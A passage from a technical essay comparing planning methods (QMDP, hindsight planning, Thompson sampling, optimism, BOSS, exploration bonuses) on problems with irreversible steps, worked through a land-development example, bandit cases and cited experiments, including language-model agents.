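| Wait | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Develop, free to undo | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The open-loop planner is exactly right when no news will come, and QMDP is when news always comes in time. In the bottom row, the open-loop planner values being able to undo development at 0 and QMDP values it at 2.4, whether or not news is coming.

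Waiting is right only if the news has more than a one-in-four chance of coming in time. QMDP is therefore wrong to wait when the chance is lower, and the open-loop planner is wrong not to wait when it is higher.

### Waiting for ever

With two periods and no news, QMDP doesn't lose much. The owner waits through the first period, then develops in the second because no later period remains in which to learn the truth. That earns 0.6, when developing at the start would have earned 1.2. With ten periods, the owner waits through nine and still earns 0.6, when developing at the start would have earned 6.

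With no final period, the owner never develops. At a discount factor of 0.95, 1 per period forever is worth 20, so developing at once is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. QMDP values waiting at 0.95 × 0.6 × 100 = 57, because it assumes that next period the owner will know whether the land is worth 100 or should be left alone. But the owner learns nothing by waiting, so the calculation is the same every period, and the owner keeps waiting and earns nothing.

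At this discount factor, a QMDP owner develops only if p is above 0.96. That threshold is right if the owner will learn the truth next period. If the owner will learn nothing more, they should develop at any p above 6/11, or about 0.55. So a method that handles irreversible steps well when it will soon get information can reject almost all of them when it won't.

### Paying for information

QMDP assumes that the truth will be revealed whatever the owner does, so it assigns no value to paying for information. Suppose the owner in the two-period problem can learn the truth only by commissioning a survey in the first period, for 0.1, while the land stands idle. Surveying is worth 2.9, and developing at once is worth 1.2. QMDP also values the survey at 2.9, but it values waiting without a survey at 3.0, so an owner who uses it waits and learns nothing. An open-loop owner also declines the survey,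 but develops instead of waiting. A Bayes-optimal owner would pay up to 1.8 for the survey.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), on robots that gather information, also says the failure occurs because planners built from solutions to fully observable problems place no value on information. The same is true of a most-likely-state planner. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) points out that such a planner's belief may therefore never change, which can leave the agent stuck in a poor state.

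QMDP can take informative actions, even where a fully informed agent never would. Littman and colleagues observed that in some problems it never takes them, but Hauskrecht notes that this isn't true in general.

A change to the land example shows how. Suppose the owner cannot simply wait, and must develop now, abandon the land for good, or pay 0.1 for the survey and decide afterwards. An owner who knew conditions were good would develop, and one who knew they were bad would abandon, so neither would commission a survey. But averaged over the two cases, developing is worth 1.2, abandoning 0 and surveying 2.9, so QMDP picks the survey. It does so only because the survey puts off the decision. QMDP would assign the same value to a fake survey that revealed nothing, if the price were the same.

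A partial fix is to model what the next observation would reveal, and to use QMDP's values only after that step. Hauskrecht tested this in a simulated maze of 20 rooms, where a robot's moves went astray 30% of the time and stopping to check for walls brought less reward than moving. Modelling that one step generally improved the robot's performance, although Hauskrecht warns against generalising from one maze.

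In the land problem with no final period, this planner will pay up to 2.85 for the survey, because the survey reveals the truth one period sooner than the free revelation the planner still assumes. The survey is really worth up to 45, the difference between 57 and 12. If no survey is on offer, the planner still waits forever, because it has only moved the assumed free revelation one period later.

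How much this matters depends on the problem. Littman and colleagues found that all the simple methods they tried came close to the best policy on very small problems from the literature, but none could solve a slightly larger and noisier robot-navigation task.

### Hindsight planning

QMDP assumes the planner will learn which environment is real, but not how later chance events will turn out. Hindsight planning assumes it will know both. The planner samples many complete futures, fixing the outcome of every chance event in each. For each action it could take now, it finds the best continuation in every sampled future, as if it knew that future in advance, and averages the results.

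*Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) describes the method for a driver looking for a parking space. In each sampled future, the planner knows which spaces will be free when the car reaches them, so it picks the one that requires the least driving and walking. The average amount of driving and walking across these futures can't be higher than the expected amount under the best real policy, because a real driver has to choose a street before seeing whether it has a space.

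Hindsight planning can therefore assign positive value to options that no amount of learning would make worth using. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 5 on heads and loses 6 on tails. The bet loses 0.5 on average, so the right to make it next period is worth nothing. A hindsight planner bets only in the futures where the coin lands heads, so it values the right at 2.5. QMDP doesn't make this mistake, because it assumes full knowledge of the coin but not of how it will land.

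Hindsight planning can still do well in practice. In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) report that their hindsight planner beat several others on many problems. One of these was FF-Replan, which plans as if each action had a predictable result and replans when the result is unexpected. They also derive conditions that guarantee hindsight planning is effective at reaching a goal, and give examples where it goes wrong.

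Values that are always too high can also be useful as upper bounds. *DESPOT* (2016), a planner for POMDPs, uses both hindsight and full-observability values this way when searching for a plan. In the land example at p = 0.8, the QMDP value of waiting is 4, so waiting can't be worth more than that. Developing is worth 5.6, so the owner can develop without asking whether any news is coming. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth somewhere between the open-loop value of 0.6 and the QMDP value of 3.0. Developing is worth 1.2, which is within that range, so the owner has to find out how likely the news is to arrive.

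## How does Thompson sampling treat a step that cannot be undone?

Thompson sampling draws one candidate environment at random and plans for that one alone, whereas the open-loop planner and QMDP weigh all the candidates before they act. William Thompson proposed the method for clinical trials, to choose which of two treatments to try next. Researchers largely ignored it until around 2010, when experiments showed how well it performs. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

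### The algorithm

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the method with a slot machine that has several arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise pays nothing. On each turn the agent does the following:

1. Draw one possible payout probability for each arm from the posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the highest drawn probability.
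3. Observe the payout and update the posterior for that arm.

In one example, the agent has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and has barely tried a third, which it expects to succeed about 40% of the time. An agent that always picked the highest average would pull the first arm forever. Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best, because Thompson sampling always chooses an action with exactly the probability that the action is optimal. It therefore experiments with the third arm but not the second, without calculating the value of experimenting.

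In an MDP, the agent draws a complete environment, with all its transition probabilities and rewards, and solves the ordinary Bellman equation for it.

### How long to keep a sample

The agent can draw a new environment at every step or keep the same one for a while. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse a version that Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, which they call posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). The agent acts in episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode it draws one environment, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. They state that PSRL is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation of this".

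A corridor puzzle that Guez and colleagues published in 2014 shows why an agent might keep acting on one sampled environment instead of drawing a new one at every step. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, x steps from each end. A reward is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent must go to one end to find out which. If it draws a new environment at every step, the reward is on the left in half the draws and on the right in the other half, so the agent wanders at random and needs x² steps on average to reach an end. The Bayes-optimal agent picks either direction and keeps going. Counting the walk back when the first end is empty, the wandering agent finds the reward after x² + x steps on average and the Bayes-optimal agent after 2x. With ten steps to each end, that is 110 steps against 20.

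The difference becomes exponential if a wrong action forces the agent to start again. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes an environment in which the agent must take the same action k times in a row, and any other action sends it back to the beginning. An agent that redraws at every step needs about 2^k actions, although k would be enough.

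PSRL walks straight to an end because it keeps its sample, but keeping the sample can also lower its return. Guez and colleagues move the starting point so that the left end is one step away and the right end is far off. The Bayes-optimal agent checks the left end first, since that takes only one step. Half the time, PSRL samples "the reward is on the right" and walks the whole corridor before checking the left end. As the corridor gets longer, PSRL's expected discounted return falls to half that of the Bayes-optimal agent.

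Later researchers have kept each sample for different lengths of time. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) redraw once per effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discounted weight. In *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) keep each sampled controller for a whole segment of operation, partly because frequent changes could make the system oscillate.

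### What planning in one sampled world leaves out

Planning inside one sampled environment leaves out two parts of the Bayes-adaptive equation: future learning and the averaging of gains against losses across environments. Because the agent plans as if it already knew the environment, it gives no value to waiting to learn more. And because the plan depends only on what an action does in the sampled environment, a disaster in another environment has no effect on it, even if that other environment is more probable.

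In the land example with p = 0.6, the owner draws "good conditions" with probability 0.6 and develops at once, which is worth 1.2 on average. With probability 0.4 the owner draws "bad conditions" and waits. The truth then comes out before the second period and the owner acts on it, so waiting is worth the full 3.0. Altogether, Thompson sampling earns

$$0.6\times 1.2+0.4\times 3.0=1.92,$$

against 3.0 for the Bayes-optimal owner. A PSRL owner who keeps one sample for both periods does worse. After drawing "bad conditions", this owner leaves the land alone even when the news is good, and so earns only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72.

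For other values of p, the average return when the owner redraws each period is 17p² − 7p:

| p | Open loop | Thompson sampling | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.72 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.28 | 5.6 |

The open-loop owner makes a mistake only when p is between about 0.55 and 0.71. In that range Thompson sampling does better because it sometimes draws "bad conditions" and waits, though for the wrong reason. For all other values of p, Thompson sampling does worse than the open-loop owner. When p is below about 0.41, it does worse on average than an owner who never develops.

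Under Thompson sampling, the owner develops in the first period with probability 0.6, whether or not development can be undone. After drawing "good conditions" the owner expects never to want to undo it, and after drawing "bad conditions" the owner doesn't develop, so being able to undo development adds nothing to either plan. But irreversibility lowers the true value of developing by 2.4. Thompson sampling earns 3.36 out of a possible 3.6 when undoing is free, and 1.92 out of a possible 3.0 when it is impossible.

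Thompson sampling does account for irreversibility within the environment it samples. If that environment has a cliff, the plan keeps away from the edge, and keeps further away if the ground there is slippery. But the plan doesn't account for the harm an irreversible step could do if the sampled environment is the wrong one.

### Telling the two omissions apart

Suppose bad conditions cost 600 per period instead of 6. At p = 0.6, developing at once is now worth 6 − 480 = −474. The open-loop owner also ignores future learning, but averages over good and bad conditions and so waits. The Thompson sampling owner develops with probability 0.6, as before, and loses 283 on average. The size of the loss cannot change this owner's behaviour as long as developing is still the best choice under good conditions.

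Guez and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where nothing remains to be learned for later and only the missing average can do harm. A risky action pays c, a loss, with probability p, and pays 1 otherwise. A safe action always pays 0. Thompson sampling takes the risky action whenever it draws the favourable case, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,\big(p\,c+1-p\big).$$

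With p = 0.9 and c = −100, this comes to 0.1 × (−89.9) = −8.99. The agent knows throughout that the safe action pays 0 and that the risky one loses 89.9 on average. No lower limit exists on how badly it can do, because making c worse doesn't make the risky choice any rarer. (BOSS, an algorithm that combines several samples optimistically, takes the risk more often still.)

When a designer wants caution, Russo and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose only among actions whose average reward under the posterior is above some minimum. This restores the averaging that Thompson sampling leaves out. A minimum of zero rules out the risky action just described, as well as development when bad conditions would mean a loss of 600.

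The constraint does not correct the neglect of future learning. In the original land example, development at p = 0.6 has a positive average, so the constraint allows it and the owner develops as often as before. The constraint can also forbid useful experiments. A minimum of zero rules out the reversible trial at p = 0.5 from the previous section, which loses 0.5 in its first period but is worth 22 over ten periods.

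### One draw is enough

An agent that acts for a long time makes many draws, and it takes only one of them to trigger an irreversible step. Suppose such a step has probability q of being the best choice, and that the agent learns nothing relevant while it holds off. Each draw then recommends the step with probability q, independently of the others, so the chance that the agent has taken it within n draws is

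$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For q = 0.01, the agent has a 63% chance of taking the irreversible step within n = 100 draws and a more than 99% chance within 500, even though it remains 99% sure throughout that the step is a mistake.

A Thompson sampling owner who gets no news will eventually develop the land, even when the expected loss is large. The QMDP owner in the previous section, who also got no news, waited forever even when developing was a good idea. With p = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, developing is worth about −118 and leaving the land alone is worth 0. The Thompson sampling owner loses only about 20 on average because they usually develop late, when discounting has shrunk the loss.

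Evidence can prevent this. If what the agent observes while it holds off halves q after every draw, the chance that it ever takes the step stays below 2%. Keeping each sample for longer also helps, because the risk depends on the number of draws rather than the number of steps. An agent that redraws every twenty steps makes five draws in a hundred steps, which lowers the 63% chance to about 5%.

Having many irreversible steps available can create the same risk as drawing many samples. If an agent could take any of a hundred such steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being a good idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one will look good in a single sample.

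### Options that are never the best in any one world

In the land example, the owner at least waits 40% of the time, because waiting and rejecting development are the same action in the first period. An owner who draws "bad conditions" therefore keeps the option to develop later, but only by accident.

Suppose instead that the owner must pay a fee of 0.1 to keep the plot for the second period, but can give it up permanently for free. The news still arrives by itself. Developing at once is best under good conditions, and giving up the plot is best under bad ones. Keeping the plot is best in neither case, so an owner who uses Thompson sampling never does it. This owner earns 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, while paying the fee and waiting for the news would be worth 2.9. The result would be the same if the fee were a hundredth of that size, because any cost of keeping an option open, however small, can be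 enough to make Thompson sampling drop it.

Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with the same structure, in which a safe choice is nearly the best in every possible world but never the best. It has n + 1 arms, and the first always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other n gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever, because it would lose more reward searching for the best arm than it would gain by finding it. Over n pulls, it gets εn less reward than an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm. It tries the others one at a time until it finds the best, which takes about n/2 pulls on average and loses about n/2 in reward. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, Thompson sampling loses about 50 and the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1.

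Nothing in this bandit is irreversible, and the Thompson sampling agent eventually finds the perfect arm. It makes up the loss if it plays for long enough without discounting, but it may never do so if early rewards count for more. Russo and colleagues make a similar point about a gambler passing the time until friends arrive. A gambler who expects to play fewer times than the machine has arms does better to stay with the best of the first few arms than to keep looking for the best of all.

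### Mushrooms and made-up bandits

The 2014 experiments by Guez and colleagues are still a useful test of how much these flaws matter outside puzzles. They compared Thompson sampling with BAMCP, a planner that searches a tree of possible future histories and approaches the Bayes-optimal plan as it gets more computing time. Both planners used the same prior and updated it the same way, so any difference between them came from the planning.

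The first task used a public data set of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour. Just over half are edible. The agent sees one mushroom at a time and either eats it or ignores it. Eating an edible mushroom scores +5, eating a poisonous one scores −15, and ignoring either scores 0. An agent that eats mushrooms at random would lose an average of about 4.6 per mushroom eaten, and one that ignores every mushroom ends with 0.

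When an agent draws an environment, it also draws whether the mushroom in front of it is poisonous, because that is part of the environment. If a mushroom is 60% likely to be edible, Thompson sampling eats it 60% of the time, even though eating it loses 3 on average. Ignoring what the agent might learn, eating has a positive expected reward only when the mushroom is more than 75% likely to be edible. Thompson sampling also makes the opposite mistake, refusing one in ten of the mushrooms that are 90% likely to be edible.

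Each run lasted 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.97, and the agent started with 0, 5 or 15 free labelled examples. BAMCP earned a positive return even with no examples, although the prior was only a rough description of real mushrooms. Thompson sampling did much better with examples than without, but its return stayed below BAMCP's in all three conditions. Giving it a simpler statistical model made its results worse. Making it keep each policy for about 33 steps, as in PSRL, also made them worse. Guez and colleagues had expected this because that version takes longer to react to what it has just eaten.

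A second task tested the suspicion that Thompson sampling was too optimistic. This time the environments were drawn from the agent's own prior, so the agent had the right model. The agent faces a series of subtasks, each with three cues and three arms. Pulling an arm gives a reward of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10. Before the agent has learned anything, these are equally likely, so the average reward is −0.8. The agent can pull any of the arms or skip to the next subtask.

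One setting controlled how much the tasks had in common. When tasks fall into a few recurring types, exploring is worthwhile because the agent can learn from a pull that loses reward now which arms to choose later. When nearly every task is of a new type, the agent learns nothing it can reuse and should skip them all. BAMCP explored and earned positive returns when the types recurred. As the tasks became more varied, it skipped more of them and its returns fell to near zero. Thompson sampling had poor returns throughout, especially when there were many types.

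Consider a task of an entirely new type. Two of the five payoffs are positive, so each arm has a 2/5 chance of looking profitable in the sampled environment. With three arms, the chance that at least one looks profitable is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^3=0.784.$$

The repeated-draw formula applies again, with q = 0.4 and n = 3, so Thompson sampling pulls an arm in 78% of the tasks that it should skip. That first pull loses 0.8 on average. An open-loop planner would never pull an arm and would finish with 0.

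Guez and colleagues found the same pattern in a third simulation, in which the agent considers a series of drilling sites, prepares the ground, and then chooses how to extract any gas or oil. A dry hole costs 1.5 and a profitable well earns 1. Thompson sampling passed over fewer sites than BAMCP and earned less.

The mistakes in these experiments are harmful but not irreversible. An agent that eats a poisonous mushroom loses 15 and moves on to the next mushroom with all its choices intact. The results are good evidence that the missing average does real harm in problems of some size, but they don't measure the further loss when a mistake also removes later choices, as development does.

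### Where the method does well

Thompson sampling is popular partly because it needs little computation. Osband and colleagues point out that PSRL needs only one sample from the posterior and one solution of an ordinary MDP per episode. Many optimistic methods search a whole family of environments, and methods that approximate the Bayes-optimal plan directly need even more computation. PSRL only requires a way to draw samples from the statistical model, so it also works with complicated models. Osband and colleagues proved a bound on its expected regret, and in their simulations it clearly outperformed UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm.

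Thompson sampling also does well when mistakes are small and the same choice comes up many times. Russo and colleagues simulate a website that picks 100 items out of 1,000 to recommend, and repeats this 20,000 times. A poor list loses at most one click. Thompson sampling lost about 72 clicks compared with a site that knew its users' tastes from the start, while a rival optimistic method lost about 115 even when tuned for this problem. On a smaller version, with 10 items out of 50, the tuned rival did slightly better. Russo and colleagues note that a company can try an online banner on a few visitors, but everyone sees a highway billboard for months, which makes experiments with billboards expensive.

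A version of the land example shows how much depends on being able to go back. Let the owner have ten periods, with p = 0.5, and let the conditions come to light only through development:

| Ten periods, p = 0.5 | Open loop | Thompson sampling | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to undo | 0 | 19.5 | 22 |
| Impossible to undo | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |

If the owner can undo development, Thompson sampling earns nearly 90% of the best possible return. The owner tries development after two periods on average and then knows what to do, whereas the open-loop owner never tries it. When development is irreversible, the first draw of "good conditions" commits the owner for all the remaining periods, at an average loss of 0.5 in each. The Thompson sampling owner behaves the same way in both rows until they develop.

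Even where the method is imperfect, fuller planning may not be worth the trouble. Guez and colleagues mention ordinary bandit problems with a discount factor close to 1, where the exact solution is hard to compute and many simple methods do about as well. They leave open which kinds of problem need Bayes-adaptive planning. The land examples suggest that problems with irreversible steps do.

### Language-model agents

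Since 2025, researchers have been building Thompson sampling into agents based on large language models. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divide the steps of PSRL among three models. The first reads a summary of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain, then writes a plausible guess about how the environment works. The second acts as if the guess were true. The third revises the summary after the episode.

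They tested the agent on several games, including one that gave it eight tries to open a lock with three different digits and another that gave it six tries to find a five-letter word. It explored more effectively than the other language-model agents in the comparison, although none of its instructions told it to explore. In a simple bandit task, the model that made the guesses tended to favour whichever arm had done best so far, and it behaved like real Thompson sampling only when they increased the randomness of its output.

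All of these tasks allow repeated attempts, and a wrong guess uses up little more than one of them. They test exploration well, but not what the agent would do if one wrong guess were final. In a customer-service task, the language model that wrote the initial list of possible faults sometimes left out the real one, and PSRL cannot recover from such an omission. This weakness would matter when a wrong guess is final, because if the initial summary leaves out the possibility that an action does permanent damage, the agent will never draw an environment in which it does.

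Researchers remain interested in the approach. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents PSRL as a template for other designers, in which the agent treats its sample "as if it reflects reality". *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to training robots. The method draws a prompt at random, lets the robot act on it for a whole attempt, and uses the result to choose later prompts better.

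The closest test of the harm such plans do comes from agents that don't use Thompson sampling. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to plan when it cannot see everything. An "aggressive" agent fills in every missing fact with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as it has observed. The aggressive agent resembles a PSRL agent in that it plans for a single complete environment, but it doesn't draw that environment in proportion to its probability. The models treated statistical hints about the environment almost as facts, which is closer to planning for the most probable environment.

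In a game of finding a coin in one of nine rooms, aggressive and conservative agents solved about the same share of problems, but the aggressive ones made far more failed moves. When they had reliable statistics about the layout, they needed around 40% fewer calls to the language model, but without statistics they saved few calls. Results were more mixed in simulated household tasks. Among agents that wrote a formal description of the problem for a separate solver, the conservative ones failed more often.

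A failed move in these simulations leaves everything unchanged, so the agent can try again. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are very harmful or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure, but they didn't test it in such settings. They also tried agents that start out aggressive and become conservative after a certain number of failures. That is a reasonable compromise when failures do little harm, but the agent switches too late if its first failure is irreversible.

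*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a setting in which an agent can explore, which reduces its reward, or commit to an answer, which ends the task and cannot be undone. Suppose the agent has two candidate answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a check would reveal the right one but reduce the reward for it by 5%. The expected reward is 0.95 for checking first and 0.6 for committing to the likelier answer. A pure Thompson sampling agent would draw one answer according to these probabilities and commit to it immediately, because it acts as if the drawn answer were known to be right. It would be right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is worse than guessing the likelier answer.

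*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) also warns that agents can make irreversible errors if they act before resolving their uncertainty. It proposes leaving the language model unchanged and training a separate controller to choose among the actions available at each point. The training compares the outcomes of different actions taken from the same situation, because records of past behaviour contain only the results of the actions the agent took.

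## Does optimism make an agent readier to take irreversible steps?

Thompson sampling randomly selects the environment the agent plans for, whereas an optimistic agent plans for the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows. On a slot machine with several arms, an optimistic agent estimates a range of plausible payout rates for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the top of that range.

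Suppose an optimistic agent has pulled one arm 1,000 times, with 600 successes, and another arm ten times, with four. The usual 95% range reaches 0.63 for the first arm and 0.70 for the second, so the agent pulls the second. If that arm keeps paying 40% of the time, the top of its range drops below 0.63 after about eight more pulls, and the agent goes back to the first arm. Those eight pulls lose about 1.6 successes on average. If the second arm really pays 70% of the time, the agent has found a better arm and can keep pulling it.

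*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) describes an optimistic agent in an MDP that keeps a set of environments consistent with its data. The agent searches for the policy and environment that together give the highest value, then follows that policy for a while. A simpler form of optimism adds a bonus to the reward of any action the agent has rarely tried.

### When the agent can correct its mistakes

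Optimism works because the agent expects at least as much reward as it can actually get. If its expectation is accurate, it is already doing well. If it gets less than it expected, the new data lower its estimate, and it tries something else. Each such result removes some uncertainty, so the agent eventually stops making these mistakes.

The last step of this argument requires that the agent can still turn to something else. In the ten-period version of the land example, p = 0.5 and only development reveals the conditions. An optimistic owner develops at once, because good conditions are still plausible:

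| Ten periods, p = 0.5 | Thompson sampling | Optimist | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to undo | 19.5 | 22 | 22 |
| Impossible to undo | −4.5 | −5 | 0 |

If the owner can undo development, optimism gives the best possible result. It beats Thompson sampling because it doesn't waste periods waiting for a favourable draw. If development is permanent, the optimist still learns the truth after one period, but too late to act on it.

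### When development is final

In the original two-period example, the news arrives whether or not the owner develops. An optimist who still finds good conditions plausible develops with certainty, which is worth 22p − 12:

| p | Optimist | Thompson sampling | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −7.6 | −0.72 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | −3.2 | −0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.28 | 5.6 |

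At p = 0.6, Thompson sampling develops only 60% of the time, so it earns more than the optimist. Above p = 12/17, or about 0.71, developing at once is correct and the optimist does better. The optimist also ignores the size of the possible loss. If the loss in bad conditions is 600 per period instead of 6, the optimist still develops at p = 0.6 and loses 474 on average, while Thompson sampling loses 283.

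An optimist also sees no reason to run a small trial. At p = 0.5, when only development reveals the conditions, the Bayes-optimal owner develops a tenth of the land first, a plan worth 2.15. The optimist develops the whole plot and loses 1 on average, because holding back nine tenths would forgo income in the most favourable environment.

The answer depends heavily on which environments the optimist counts as plausible. When the owner gets no news, p = 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95, an optimistic owner who counts a 1% chance as plausible develops immediately and loses about 118. An optimistic owner who ignores environments with a probability below 5% never develops and loses nothing. Thompson sampling loses about 20, as before. A strict cut-off can therefore make an optimist safer than Thompson sampling, but the cut-off does not depend on how much is at stake.

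Optimism can also make an agent too reluctant to take an irreversible step. Suppose the owner at p = 0.6 can sell the plot in the first period for 4. Keeping it is worth 3 to the Bayes-optimal owner, who sells. The optimist expects to earn 10 by developing, so turns down the offer, develops, and earns 1.2 on average. Optimism makes an agent readier to take irreversible steps with uncertain results, but less ready to take those with known results when the alternative is uncertain.

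### Taking the best of several samples

BOSS, short for "best of sampled set", lies between Thompson sampling and full optimism. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes the algorithm, which draws K environments from the posterior and merges them into one. In each state of the merged environment, the planner chooses both an action and which of the K samples determines the result. It can use whichever sample is most favorable in each state, so the merged environment looks at least as good as any single sample. BOSS draws new samples whenever the agent has tried some action in some state B times.

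With K = 1, BOSS plans like Thompson sampling. As K grows, it becomes more likely that at least one sample makes a risky step look good. Guez and colleagues worked out the effect for the one-shot choice, where a risky action loses 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise gains 1. BOSS takes the risk unless all K samples show the bad case, so its expected reward is

$$(1-0.9^K)\times(-89.9).$$

The land example follows the same pattern, with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^K that the owner develops in the first period:

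| Samples K | One-shot choice | Land, p = 0.6 | Land, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.99 | 1.92 | −0.72 |
| 2 | −17.1 | 1.49 | −2.10 |
| 5 | −36.8 | 1.22 | −4.78 |
| 10 | −58.6 | 1.20 | −6.68 |

The posterior is the same in every row of a column. Only the number of samples changes.

Asmuth and colleagues' performance guarantee requires many samples, because at least one has to be as favourable as the real environment. By the formula in their proof, 59 samples are enough to make this 90% likely in a given state. In the one-shot choice, an agent with 59 samples takes the risky action 99.8% of the time and loses about 89.7 on average.

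Redrawing the samples more often doesn't necessarily help. Guez and colleagues link many of these choices in a row, each with its own independent risk. The agent can't use what it learns from one choice to judge the next, so BOSS repeats the mistake at every new state.

Asmuth and colleagues tested BOSS on a chain of five states, with K = 5. One action moves the agent along the chain towards a large reward, and the other returns it to the start for a small one. Each action has the other's effect 20% of the time. The best policy scores 3,677 over 1,000 steps. When the agent had to learn only one slip probability for each action, BOSS scored 3,651, while an agent that planned with the average model scored 3,257. The extra samples brought no advantage when the agent had to learn every transition separately. BOSS then scored 3,003, the average-model agent 3,078, and a method that draws one sample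 at a time 3,158. After a mistake in this task, the agent at worst has to walk back along the chain, so the scores don't reflect the danger in the one-shot choice.

In their 2012 paper on Bayes-adaptive planning, Guez and colleagues describe BOSS methods as generally robust but prone to exploring too much. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, a later version, SmartSampler, increased reward and reduced computation by adjusting the number of samples to the variance of the posterior.

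### Adding a bonus for the unfamiliar

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, avoid sampling altogether. Their planner uses the average model and holds its beliefs b fixed, as an open-loop planner does, but adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

$$\tilde V_H(b,s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid b,s,a)\,\tilde V_{H-1}(b,s')\Big]$$

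Here H is the number of steps left, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, including any imaginary trials built into the prior. The constant β scales the bonus.

Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H² and rewards between 0 and 1, the planner never values a state below its Bayes-optimal value. The bonus is large enough to cover anything the agent could gain by updating its beliefs. They also prove that the planner comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy in all but a limited number of steps.

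A competing method uses a bonus of β/√n, which shrinks more slowly than Kolter and Ng's. After about 100 trials, it is ten times as large for the same β, so the agent explores much more. Kolter and Ng's bonus can leave an agent permanently using a slightly worse option. They accept this because a Bayes-optimal agent may do the same when further search would lose more reward than it gains. In their test on the five-state chain, the theoretical value of β was 72, but the planner did best with 2.5.

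In the land example, suppose the owner plans with average payoffs and adds a bonus of 1 for each period of development while the conditions are unknown. At p = 0.5, the bonus raises the average payoff from −0.5 to +0.5, so the owner develops.

- If the owner can undo development and only developing reveals the conditions, the bonus corrects the open-loop owner's mistake. Over ten periods, the owner earns 22 instead of nothing.
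- If development is permanent and the news will arrive anyway, the bonus creates a mistake. Over two periods, the owner loses 1 on average, while waiting would have been worth 2.5.

The bonus is the same in both cases because it depends on how often the owner has tried development, not on what the owner could do with the result. It also lowers the owner's probability threshold for developing from 6/11 to 5/11, further below the correct value of 12/17.

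### Experiments with cheap, useless and short-lived information

Klenske and Hennig tested an exploration bonus on simulated control tasks. Their version adds a cost for the variance that will remain in the controller's parameter estimates after the next input, so the controller will give up some performance to reduce that variance. They compared it with an oracle given the true parameters, a certainty-equivalent controller, and their approximation to dual control. They ran each of the four controllers 50 times on each task, using the same set of random seeds for each controller.

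| Mean cost (lower is better) | Oracle | Certainty-equivalent | With bonus | Approximate dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a period of cheap errors | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Drifting parameters | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the cart task, the controller first has to hold a cart still on a rail whose slope is uncertain. For the next few steps, errors in the cart's position aren't penalized, and then the controller has to move the cart precisely to one side and the other. The best time to experiment is this middle period. The bonus controller started experimenting immediately, while errors were heavily penalized, because its bonus doesn't account for the penalty-free period ahead. The dual controller held the cart still, experimented vigorously once the penalty was lifted, and then used what it had learned. The certainty-equivalent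 controller learned little and was poorly prepared when the cart had to move.

The second task has two unknown parameters, but only one affects the part of the rail where the cart must go. The bonus counts uncertainty about both equally, so the controller that uses it sometimes spent effort on the irrelevant one. The dual controller looked ahead along the planned route and ignored the irrelevant parameter. Its advantage over certainty equivalence on this task was fairly small compared with the run-to-run variation in cost, which was about 5.

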